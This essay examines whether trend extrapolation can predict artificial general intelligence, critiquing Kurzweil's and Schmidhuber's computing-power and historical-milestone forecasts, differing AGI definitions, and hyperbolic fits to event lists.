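# Can trends in AI progress predict artificial general intelligence?

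## What a trend forecast of general AI claims

To make a trend forecast of artificial general intelligence, someone takes a quantity that has changed steadily, extends its curve and reads off the date when AI will match human beings. The quantity might be the computing power that a dollar buys, the time between great events in history, or the scores of AI models on tests. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, both published forecasts of this kind. Newer forecasts rely on curves that research organisations such as Epoch AI and METR maintain.

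Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace this kind of forecast to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended his law to human thought, and he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His coal figures may have been accurate, but they didn't measure thought. Forecasts about AI can make the same mistake of extending a trend to something the data don't measure.

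### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) similarly calls for a model capable of "the full range of human problem solving", but says it need not solve every problem the way a person would. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that a writer named Gubrud had already used it.

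Many forecasters mean something else by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, calls AGI "a family of related concepts" and collects the definitions in use. Five of these definitions show how much they vary.

| Definition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Economic task completion | Perform most economically valuable work at or above human level |
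| Cognitive equivalence | Match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult |
| Top-expert dominance | Match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Recursive self-improvement | Automate all or nearly all of AI research and development |
| Transformative AI | Change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

These definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest to meet. A system could do most paid work and still fall short of the best experts, and whether AI transforms society depends on how people adopt it as well as on what it can do. The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition but not another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely agreed with them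 about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047 and of "full automation of labor" by 2116. Some gap is reasonable because the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability, but 69 years is a large gap, and different wordings of the same question shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their text, and they define high-level machine intelligence inconsistently. In one place it means machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another it means machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person, so it is worth checking the survey's own wording before quoting the 2047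 figure.

Some forecasts that seem to disagree about dates are predicting different events. A computer scientist who expects AGI to exist in a laboratory by 2030 and an economist who expects it to have no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

### Doubling times and straight lines

Trend extrapolation means fitting a line to past values of a measured quantity and extending that line into the future. Many of the quantities that AI forecasters plot have grown exponentially, at least for a while: they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The usual way to state the speed is the doubling time, the time that such a quantity takes to double. If x₀ is the value today and T is the doubling time, then the value after a time t is

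x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Take a quantity that stands at 1 in 2020 and doubles every year. It reaches 2 in 2021, 4 in 2022, 32 in 2025 and 1,024 in 2030. On an ordinary chart the first half of this history hugs the bottom and the last two years look like a wall. A logarithmic scale spaces the axis by ratios, so that the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 512 to 1,024. Every year now lifts the curve by the same height, and the plot is a straight line. The algebra gives the same result. Taking the base-2 logarithm of both sides yields

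log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/T

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/T.

Exponential trends appeal to forecasters because they are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which are easy to extend. The time until the quantity reaches a target is t = T · log₂(target/x₀), where T is the doubling time and x₀ is the current value. If the quantity is 1,024 in 2030 and doubles every year, it will reach about one million after ten doublings, in 2040. A forecaster who sets the target ten times too low will get a date about 3.3 doublings too early, which is a little over three years if the quantity doubles every year and 33 years if it doubles every decade.

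Some series cannot keep doubling for long. A test score of 57%, for example, cannot double again because the maximum is 100%.

### The four parts of a forecast

Every forecast of this kind has the same four parts, whether or not the forecaster spells them out:

1. A measured series. Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so the forecaster plots a proxy, a quantity that people can measure, in its place.
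2. A fitted line through the past values, with a slope that forecasters often state as a doubling time.
3. A threshold, the value of the proxy at which the forecaster says AGI has arrived.
4. A reason to think that the series tracks general intelligence, so that a system which reaches the threshold really has it.

A current forecast illustrates these parts, though its target is narrower than AGI. The series comes from METR, which tests AI models and measures how long a task, in skilled-human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The line is the growth in this length, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, as Sarma and colleagues report, with signs of a faster pace at the end. The threshold is a week-long subproject, which AI agents could carry out by the late 2020s at the seven-month pace. The link is the belief that such agents could automate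 much of AI research and so speed up everything after it. METR's measurements support the series and the line, but they do not by themselves establish that a week is the right length or that success on METR's tasks carries over to research.

People tend to argue about a forecast's trend line because it has data behind it, but the threshold the line must reach is often only somebody's opinion. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) considers an expert who says that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain level of power, and who uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to find the date. A reader who accepts this forecast is trusting the expert's judgement that this much power will produce AI. Sometimes it is hard even to tell what the threshold is. Armstrong and colleagues remark that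 when an author predicts an AI "Omega point" (Schmidhuber's term) in 2040, one has to read carefully to work out what would count as one.

The link can fail even when a proxy has worked well elsewhere. Roitblat gives the example of vocabulary. Among children who grow up with the same language, the number of words a child knows has some relation to general intelligence, so intelligence tests came to include it. But designers choose a language model's vocabulary, so its size no longer correlates with general intelligence, even though it can be counted just as exactly.

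A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two kinds of failure. A company sells a digital reference library and wants to know when the library will answer questions as well as a human librarian. The library held one million volumes in 2020, and that number reliably doubles every two years. An adviser judges that a librarian's knowledge amounts to 64 million volumes. Reaching that size takes six doublings, or 12 years, so the company announces that the library will match a librarian in 2032.

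Suppose the count is accurate and the library grows exactly as planned. If the adviser's threshold was a thousand times too low, the library needs about ten more doublings and the true date is 2052. But if answering questions depends on understanding what the visitor wants, and adding books doesn't improve that understanding, then no number of books is enough and the forecast has no correct date. The company would not discover either mistake by counting its books more carefully each year.

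### Why the line should continue

A forecaster also needs a reason to extend the trend. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish causal models from non-causal ones. In a causal model, such as those in physics, stated facts about a situation produce the outcome, and different facts would have produced a different one. In a non-causal model, the forecaster extends a pattern without knowing what drives it. Armstrong and colleagues count Moore's law as a highly successful example.

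The same curve can appear in a causal or a non-causal argument. "Computing has become cheaper at a regular rate for decades and will go on doing so" is non-causal. "It will go on because chip makers earn enough from each generation of chips to pay for the next" is causal, and a critic can check the chip makers' earnings. Kurzweil's argument is causal. According to Fisher and Severini, he holds that each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-curve, while a steeper successor takes over, so that technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

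One can test a causal model by examining its assumptions, but a non-causal model makes few of its assumptions explicit, so it is hard to accept or reject on grounds better than taste. Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual resiliency check, in which one imagines that history had gone slightly differently and considers whether the pattern would still have appeared. Moore's law does well, since it is difficult to think of a plausible recent history in which technological civilisation continued and computers did not improve exponentially. However, the law may depend on a free market, since Russian computers fell far behind Western ones. The check relies on opinions about histories that never happened, so it is better for exposing assumptions than for determining whether they are true.

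Knowing what drives the proxy does not settle whether the proxy leads to AGI. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish achievements that need "grind", which enough work and money will produce, from those that need "insight", meaning an idea nobody has had yet. Grind is fairly predictable, and Moore's law may be the extreme case of it. Insight is not. It is hard to say, for example, when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Most forecasts from Moore's law assume that once computers are powerful enough, grind will do the rest. If AGI needs new ideas, its date will be far less certain than the computing trend suggests, even if that trend continues. In Fisher and Severini's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly makes the arrival of a "posthuman" future depend on two separate conditions, that present trends continue and that superintelligence is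 feasible at all. He thinks both are likely but not guaranteed.

### The no-curve objection

Some critics think it is too early to discuss trend lines, because progress toward general intelligence has no measured curve to extend, or has a flat one. This no-curve objection can mean three different things.

They may mean that no measure exists. Roitblat writes that "we do not have a quantitative way to estimate how close we are" to general intelligence. His reason is that building it is an ill-structured problem, with no fixed set of moves and so no way to score whether a given move brought the goal nearer. He finds little justification for published estimates of progress, including one that AI had 88% of the necessary capabilities. If he is right, forecasters have no measurements of progress toward general intelligence to extrapolate. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* makes a milder complaint,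 that there is a "lack of clarity" about how to measure general intelligence, and proposes a framework to address it.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose one candidate for the missing measure. They divide the cognition of a well-educated adult into ten abilities, weight each at 10%, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. A total of 100% means AGI. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scores 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scores 57%. They point out that the total does not directly predict automation. Roitblat disputes the tests themselves, holding that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines because the training data include similar tests and much of the material they are based on.

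Another critic accepts that a measure exists but argues that AI scores about zero on it. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people. Its author listed a score of 0.0% for each OpenAI model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5 and wrote that a chart of the scores would "mostly just be a flat line". Commenters replied that the announcement behind these figures did not mention most of the older models, and that the leaderboard by then showed 0.8% for GPT-4.5. Newer models have since scored far higher, but the same argument can be made about any test that AI still fails, or without a test. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another post on the forum, lists six problems, including continual learning and data efficiency, and asserts that language models "have made no progress on any of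 these problems". In the figures of Hendrycks and colleagues, the total more than doubled, but the score for long-term memory storage (the ability to keep learning new things) was 0% for both models.

A critic may instead accept that scores are rising but deny that they measure generality. The 2030 post compares AI benchmarks to the Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. That rating rose sharply within a few years, but nobody took it for progress toward AGI, because it measured one narrow skill. Roitblat argues on logical grounds that passing a test does not show whether a system used a method that works only on that test or one that works generally. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) raises the more limited concern that an average score can rise because of a few abilities while others stay weak.

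These positions are not all compatible, since someone who says that no measure exists cannot also report that it reads zero. Anyone who cites a flat line on one test but dismisses rising lines on all the others needs to explain why that test is special. The 2030 post's explanation is that ARC-AGI-2 reveals differences between machines and people that most benchmarks miss, but the post adds that even a perfect score would not show that a system is AGI. The objections also call for different evidence. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-2 count against the claim of a flat line but do not answer the complaint about generality.

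## Kurzweil's and Schmidhuber's forecasts from computing power

Kurzweil and Schmidhuber both use computing power as a proxy for AI progress, with the capacity of a human brain as the threshold. They take an estimate of how much computing a brain does and extend the trend in falling computing prices to estimate the year in which a machine will do as much. Neither thinks a fast enough machine is automatically intelligent, so each also needs a reason to expect the right software at about the same time.

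### Kurzweil's price-performance curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Moore's law counts only the transistors on a chip. Price-performance also reflects better chip designs and applies to machines without transistors, so Kurzweil could extend his curve back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. Relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits came later, so Moore's law covers only the fifth technology in the trend.

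Even on a logarithmic scale, Kurzweil's points bend upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this double exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His formula for the data is

S(t) = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

where t is the year and S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. In 1900 the formula gives one calculation every 28 hours or so. In 2000 it gives about 2.5 billion per second.

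*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) warns about data selection in Kurzweil's plots and credits the warning to Schmidhuber. The worry is reasonable because Kurzweil chose famous machines, and machines often become famous because they were unusually fast or cheap for their time.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the curve by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. For example, engineers use existing computers to design new ones. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate. When one technology's S-curve levels off, another technology takes over. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

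He backs this up with a small model. Let V be the computing speed that a unit of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and N the world's spending on computing. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and people gain new knowledge in proportion to the total computing they buy:

V = aW and dW/dt = bNV

If spending stays constant, knowledge and speed both grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially too, so that N = N₀e^(gt), the solution is

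W = W₀ · exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

which is a double exponential. (Kurzweil prints a different solution. As written, it simplifies to an exponential of t², which accelerates far less. His equations support his conclusion, but his algebra doesn't.)

The weak point of this model is its assumption that doubling computing power always doubles the new knowledge produced per year, however much people have already discovered. The model has no term for good ideas becoming harder to find, which would slow growth.

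### How much computing a brain does

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He predicts that a $1,000 computer will match one brain "around the year 2023", and his formula reaches that value late in 2023. Elsewhere in the same essay, he says that personal computers will match the brain by around 2020 and supercomputers by 2010.

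In a note in the essay, Kurzweil says his figures from 2000 onwards assume a type of calculation suited to neural networks, which he thinks is at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary type. The quantity on the chart therefore changes when the forecast begins. The printed formula shows no jump at 2000, and it is hard to tell how much this assumption affects the forecast dates. Kurzweil estimates that a factor of 100 corresponds to about six years.

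In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil distinguished two thresholds of computing power, which *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) summarises. The brain performs about 10^16 synaptic transactions per second, and imitating each one takes about 1,000 calculations, so a full emulation needs 10^19 calculations per second. But Kurzweil thought 10^16 calculations per second would be enough for a machine that does what each brain region does without copying every synapse. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, uses the smaller number.

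Kurzweil bases the smaller number partly on a program by Lloyd Watts, described in the 2001 essay, that models a significant part of the human auditory system and can locate and identify sounds. He adds that efficient simulations of this kind need about 1,000 times less computing than the neurons could theoretically perform, citing speculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. The hearing example alone does not show whether planning or reasoning could be simulated with a similar reduction in computing.

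*Can Intelligence Explode?* reports that different methods of estimating the brain's computing power consistently give between 10^15 and 10^16. The methods are counting neurons and synapses, scaling up from simulations of tiny parts of the brain, and comparing speech recognition programs with the auditory cortex. The paper cites Kurzweil's 2005 book for all of this, so it does not independently confirm his estimate.

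Kurzweil argues that even large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power barely matter, because exponential growth soon makes up the difference. On his own formula he is right. If the brain needs 10^19 calculations per second instead of 2 × 10^16, the date when a $1,000 computer matches it moves from 2023 to 2031. But this depends on how fast computing power grows. Starting from the formula's value for 2000, a $1,000 computer needs about 23 doublings to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. It gets there in 2023 if the doublings take a year each, and in 2046 if they take two years each. An error of a factor of two in the doubling time therefore changes the date more than an error of a factor of 500 in the brain estimate.

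The price of $1,000 is also a choice. It suits a forecast of when ordinary people will own such a machine, but the first AGI could run on something far more expensive. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* notes that in December 2021 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's Fugaku, sustained 488 petaflops, or about 5 × 10^17 operations per second, and concludes that the hardware to simulate a brain already existed. That speed is almost 50 times Kurzweil's smaller threshold but only a twentieth of the larger one. Having this hardware did not give Fugaku's owners an AGI, and Kurzweil never said it would.

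### From enough hardware to 2029 and 2045

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, work out the methods each region uses, and rebuild them in computers. Scanning would improve exponentially because the technologies it depends on do. He also expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s, after which they could learn from everything people had written.

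Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* gives the resulting timeline: $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020, computers would be able to simulate an entire brain by 2025, and machine intelligence would match human intelligence "in range and subtlety" by 2030. People usually quote 2029 instead, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil has often named it as the year when AI will match "everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, this would require more than AGI, because people also do physical work such as cooking and bricklaying.

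Kurzweil's formulas describe the price of computing and have no term for software, so none of them produces the year 2029. The years between adequate hardware and 2029 must be time he allowed for brain science, and he chose the length by judgement. The timing is tight even on his own assumptions, because the scanning method he considered most practical uses robots the size of blood cells that travel through the brain's capillaries, and he expected those by around 2030.

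Kurzweil's other famous date, 2045, is his forecast for the Singularity. By then, in a line that *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes, "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. A number like a billion could come from the same price curve. In 2001 he put the capacity of all human brains together at 2 × 10^26 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2049. At that price, a trillion dollars would buy a billion times as much.

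Kurzweil also expects machines to speed up their own improvement. *Can Intelligence Explode?* includes a simple version of this argument. Suppose researchers double the speed of computers every two years, and then the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, their speed would become infinite after four years. Kurzweil says instead that growth rates will stay finite, and that the curve will look vertical only to people with today's brains. Both versions treat faster thinking as all that research requires, but even much faster researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

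### Schmidhuber's version

In 2006, Schmidhuber made a similar forecast in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. He wrote that computers were getting about 1,000 times faster per decade, "give or take a few years", and that some would match brains in raw computing power by 2015. He cited "frequent estimates" for this and did not calculate the brain's capacity himself. He expected that between 2030 and 2040 single machines would approach the power of all human brains combined. He also expected his Omega point in that period, a date he derived from the shrinking intervals between historic events. In an earlier paper, *The New AI*, he remarked that the year of brain parity "happens to coincide" with the next date in his historical series, so he did not present the hardware forecast and the series as one calculation.

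In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) estimated that supercomputers had roughly 1% of a brain's raw power. He predicted that they would be at least a million times faster by 2031, which would give them 10,000 "brain powers". He expected general problem-solvers to exceed most if not all humans "in many domains of commercial interest". This is a narrower claim than a forecast of AGI, and he called it a trivial prediction because so many experts would agree with it.

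He later gave a slower rate for computing, a tenfold improvement every five years. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement takes fifteen years instead of ten, and the doubling time is about a year and a half instead of one year. The table starts from his figure of 1% of a brain in 2006 and shows when a supercomputer would reach 100%.

| Growth in computing power | If the brain estimate is right | If the brain needs 1,000 times more |
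|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times per decade | 2013 | 2023 |
| 10 times per five years | 2016 | 2031 |

The higher the threshold, the longer the delay caused by the slower rate. If the human race has the capacity of ten billion brains, a machine that starts at 1% of one brain must become 10^12 times more powerful to match it. This takes 40 years at Schmidhuber's original rate and 60 at the slower one, so the machine would match humanity's combined power in 2046 or 2066. Even the earlier date is six years after 2040.

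So under an exponential trend, misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 shifts the forecast by only ten or fifteen years. But the trend doesn't limit the error if machines lack something other than computing power.

### Allen's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that computing power was not the main obstacle. They did not rule out a singularity, but thought it would be "a very long time coming". According to AI Impacts' analysis, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that getting the software requires understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

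They argued that what they call the complexity brake would keep scientists from understanding the brain in time. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them as saying that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Progress in brain science is also irregular, and they saw no sign that it was accelerating exponentially. Duplicating the brain runs into the same difficulty, because even with a perfect scan of where the parts are, researchers would still need to know how each part behaves. They thought AI research was also far from building intelligence from scratch and was not speeding up.

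Kurzweil's equations leave out the complexity brake. He assumes that a given amount of computing always produces the same amount of new knowledge. Allen and Greaves think knowledge about the brain keeps getting harder to gain. If the difficulty rises fast enough, cheaper computing won't accelerate brain science at all.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was mocking. Allen had cited only the 2001 essay, while Kurzweil had written the book specifically to answer critics who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. The complaint may be fair, but it doesn't address how complicated the brain is.

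In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that the brain's initial design is compact. The human genome contains only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, so he estimated that the design takes up about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He concluded that the brain's trillions of connections must come from a modest set of instructions used over and over, and that researchers can look for those repeating patterns instead of deciphering every connection separately.

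This is a good reply to the claim that every detail of the brain must be discovered separately, but a weaker reason to expect success by a particular year. Short instructions can be very hard to understand, and these only work inside a growing embryo. Kurzweil also says that the brain's complexity increases by a factor of more than ten million as a person interacts with the world, so a machine with the right innate design would still have a great deal to learn.

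AI Impacts finds the opposite fault in Allen and Greaves, who say that progress is slow and the goal is far off but measure neither the speed nor the distance. Without both, nobody can tell whether 2045 is too early. Later progress has undercut their dismissal of building AI from scratch more than their other claims. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that learn from data, and nobody had to scan a brain to build them. This is also awkward for Kurzweil, who found reverse engineering the brain the most compelling route.

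### Whether algorithms keep up

In both papers Schmidhuber says he is "convinced" that software will keep pace with hardware. Part of his evidence is theoretical and comes from two designs for general intelligence that have mathematical proofs of optimality. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an agent that considers every program that might be generating what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine is a program that rewrites any part of its code once it has proved that the change will help it. No computer can run AIXI, and Schmidhuber conceded that the Gödel machine did not yet have practical implementations.

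His other evidence is practical work on LSTM, a neural network he and his colleagues had developed that can remember things over long sequences. In one test, the network learned strings made of some number of a's, then the same number of b's, then the same number of c's. It trained only on strings with up to ten of each letter, but could then handle strings with 1,000 or more of each. Earlier networks of this type had either failed to learn such rules or failed to extend them to much longer strings. This was real progress, though counting letters is still far from general intelligence.

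Schmidhuber's account of recent history suggests that software does not have to keep up with hardware, because some old algorithms were already good enough and needed only faster machines. In the 2007 paper, he attributes much of the progress in practical AI since 1990 to better hardware, with "few if any obvious fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs". IBM's computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov with a fairly standard algorithm on a fast machine. Speech recognition and machine translation started to become feasible on personal computers mainly because those had become 1,000 times more powerful. He expected many more hard tasks to become easy in the same way, "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms".

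I would put more weight on this than on the optimality proofs, but it has a limit.

It applies to tasks that already have a workable method, and nobody in 2007 could say which of the missing abilities had one.

### Would the pattern survive a different history?

Allen and Greaves dispute the step from hardware to intelligence, not the computing trend itself. Armstrong and colleagues apply their counterfactual resiliency check to the law that Kurzweil says underlies the trend. Under this check, if a pattern would not survive small changes in history, then the pattern is unreliable, our beliefs about what could have happened are wrong, or the forecaster has relied on an unstated assumption.

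Kurzweil applies his law to the evolution of life and to all technology, including computers. Armstrong and colleagues find it easy to imagine events that would have disrupted such a timetable. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks could have started a small industrial revolution. A second, more virulent Black Death could have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can also lose technologies, as happened in Tasmania. Anyone who believes that a universal law determines the rate of progress must hold that none of this would have made much difference, which contradicts what most biologists and historians think.

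Armstrong and colleagues searched the literature and found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law. They conclude that it is "almost certainly in error" and works better as a literary device than as a scientific theory. A defender could answer that a meteor would only postpone the acceleration. Progress may still tend to speed up, but a law whose schedule can slip by a billion years cannot help forecasters choose between 2029 and 2129.

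Progress in some technologies has already stalled. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* point out that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976. One of them replies that satellites replaced fast spy planes and that supersonic airliners were unprofitable. This explanation shows that a technology can stall when people no longer want to pay for further improvements.

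The computing trend does much better, since it is hard to imagine a recent technological civilisation without it. Armstrong and colleagues add that the trend has continued through changes of technology, so removing any one invention would probably not have stopped it. Their example, the move "from transistors to GPUs", is a poor one because GPUs are made of transistors. Kurzweil's series from relays to integrated circuits is a better example.

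But Kurzweil's forecast depends on the universal law, which is his reason for expecting a new technology to take over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Without the law, the computing curve is a non-causal trend with an excellent record, and a forecaster who extends it to 2045 needs another reason to expect the next replacement to arrive on time.

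## Forecasts from historical milestones

Kurzweil and Schmidhuber also use lists of major past events, rather than the price of computers, to argue that history is accelerating. They point out that the gaps between the events keep getting shorter. Their proxy is the time between events, and their forecast date is when the gaps shrink to zero.

### Schmidhuber's two series

In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber listed what he considered the greatest moments in the history of computing. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage came up with the programmable computer between 1834 and 1840. Between 1931 and 1941, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing laid the theoretical foundations and Konrad Zuse built the first working programmable computer. Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps between these moments are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years.

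If the gaps keep halving, the next event is due 25 years after the Web, in 2015, and the one after that 12.5 years later. There are infinitely many gaps, but they add up to a finite time:

1990 + 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + 3.125 + … = 1990 + 50 = 2040

Each new event falls halfway between the previous one and 2040, so the events get closer together as they approach that year and never pass it. Schmidhuber calls the limit the Omega point, a name he took from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He introduced the calculation as "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking".

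The limit depends heavily on the year chosen for each event. If the last two gaps are a and b years long, and later gaps shrink by the same ratio, the events converge b²/(a − b) years after the last one. Dating Babbage's idea to 1834 and Zuse's computer to 1941 gives 2031. Dating Babbage's idea to 1840 and using Gödel's 1931 work instead of Zuse's computer gives 2099. The event dates all come from Schmidhuber's list, and he gets 2040 by treating the ratio as exactly one half.

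In 2006, Schmidhuber extended the pattern to the whole of human history. He defined a lifetime as 80 years and counted back from 2040 in powers of two, starting with 2⁹ = 512 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Events Schmidhuber places there |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BC | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
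| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing and the first high civilisations |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek science and democracy, major Asian religions |
| 16 | AD 760 | Printing in China, spread of Islamic science |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, European printing, voyages of exploration |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, start of the industrial revolution |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, structure of DNA |
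| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |
| ¼ | 2020 | Still in the future when he wrote |

He allows an error of "not much more than 10 percent" on each date, presumably as a share of its distance from 2040.

This list doesn't independently confirm the year 2040, because Schmidhuber assumed that year and counted backwards from it. Most of the entries could not confirm it anyway. If the Omega point were in 2100, every date in the table would move 60 years later, which is within the 10% error for the seven oldest entries. Only the five most recent entries can distinguish 2040 from 2100, and the last of those was still in the future when he wrote.

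The events also don't measure intelligence. The spacing between the bow and arrow, the printing press and the Web doesn't imply that the next great event will be a thinking machine. Schmidhuber expects AI because of a separate argument about computing power and his confidence in his own field's methods.

### Why shrinking gaps lead to a date

Schmidhuber says that history has sped up exponentially, and the gaps between historical events do shrink exponentially from one event to the next. But over calendar time, the number of events per year grows faster than any exponential.

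If the gaps between events halve each time and T years remain before the limit, the next event comes after T/2 years, so events arrive at a rate of 2/T per year. A century before the limit, one event arrives every 50 years; ten years before, one every five years; and one year before, one every six months. The rate grows without bound as T approaches zero.

An exponential never does this. Each doubling takes the same time, so the quantity has a finite value at every date. Schmidhuber's rate of events doubles too, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. If y is the rate, k and C are constants and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite, the two kinds of growth are:

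Exponential: dy/dt = ky, so y = y₀e^(kt)

Hyperbolic: dy/dt = y²/C, so y = C/(t* − t)

When y doubles, an exponential grows twice as fast, but a hyperbola grows four times as fast.

A forecaster who extends an exponential must choose a threshold, such as an estimate of how much computing a brain does, to get a date. A hyperbola gives a date, t*, without a threshold, but t* is the point where the formula breaks down. The world can't have infinitely many revolutions in one year, so something must interrupt the pattern before t*, and the formula can't be used to predict when or how.

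### Kurzweil's milestone chart

The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's 2005 book plots major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next event. Kurzweil describes the acceleration as exponential. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) reanalysed a version of the chart and found that the acceleration is hyperbolic.

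Korotayev used the version whose dates he could trace. It rests on a list by Theodore Modis of 27 "canonical milestones", which starts with the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He converted each gap into a rate of milestones per year, then looked for the end date that gave the closest fit. The result was

y = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the year. The curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates. Its constant is very close to 2, the value for gaps that exactly halve, so Modis's list has nearly the same pattern as Schmidhuber's but converges eleven years earlier.

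The year 2029 is also Kurzweil's usual date for human-level AI, but he didn't get it from this chart. Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil didn't notice his own milestones followed a hyperbola, even though he printed one a few pages away to illustrate a mathematical singularity. The fitted equation has an infinite rate of milestones in 2029, which is different from human-level AI arriving that year.

Korotayev had "serious doubts" about such lists and still has many complaints about the choice and dating of events. A second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, persuaded him to take them seriously. Modis and Panov worked independently and shared no sources. For the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few match. Yet Panov's list also fits a hyperbola almost perfectly, with a constant of about 1.9 and an end date of 2027.

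This agreement is less impressive than it looks. If someone lists three events between a billion and 100 million years ago, three between 100 million and 10 million years ago, and so on towards the present, the gaps will shrink roughly in proportion to the time remaining, and a hyperbola will fit the whole list well. The close fits show that Modis and Panov both spread their events fairly evenly over a logarithmic timescale. That spacing may reflect the course of history or how people tend to choose events for such lists.

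The end date is also less certain than the close fit suggests. Moving it by twenty years makes no visible difference to the fit for events millions of years ago, so the date depends on the last few entries. Panov's own method gave 2004 for his list, 23 years earlier than Korotayev's date.

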